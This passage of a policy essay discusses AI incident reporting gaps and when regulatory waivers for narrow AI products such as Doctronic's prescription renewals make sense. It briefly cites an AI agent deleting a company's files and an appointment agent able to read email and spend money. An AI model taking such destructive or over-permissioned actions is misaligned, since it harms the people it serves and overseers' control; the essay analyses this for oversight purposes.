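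The reports may also be hard to compare. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found inconsistent definitions of an incident, weak monitoring and no common reporting form. Public databases are less useful for incidents involving agents because, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), they contain mostly high-level information that was already public or that someone volunteered. Investigators would need an agent's activity logs to find out why it deleted a company's files, much as the NTSB needed Uber's data to reconstruct what the car had detected.

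A better reporting rule would copy the useful part of California's system for driverless cars by requiring the number of uses alongside the number of harms for each version of the model. It would still miss harms that nobody noticed, as Utah's complaint counts do.

### The case for narrow uses

Supporters of relief have a good reply to much of this. A legislature can consider AI products separately, and many companies seeking waivers sell a narrow product that the government can stop. Prescription renewals can be counted and compared with those at ordinary clinics. A bad renewal usually harms one patient, and Utah can end Doctronic's agreement at any time. Dental software and tools that check drug doses are similar. The experience with drones and driverless cars is directly useful for these products, and refusing all relief would prevent the collection of data that critics want.

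The reply is weaker if the product runs on a general-purpose model that another company can change. A clinic's software, for instance, might behave differently after the model's developer updates the model. The agreement could require the product's maker to keep using the tested version, or to repeat the tests and restore human review after a change. Either condition would have drawbacks. For example, an old version may lack a security fix.

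A narrow purpose is also not enough if the software has broad powers. An agent sold to book medical appointments might be able to read a patient's email and spend their money. A waiver should therefore list the actions the software may take, as Utah's agreement with Doctronic does.
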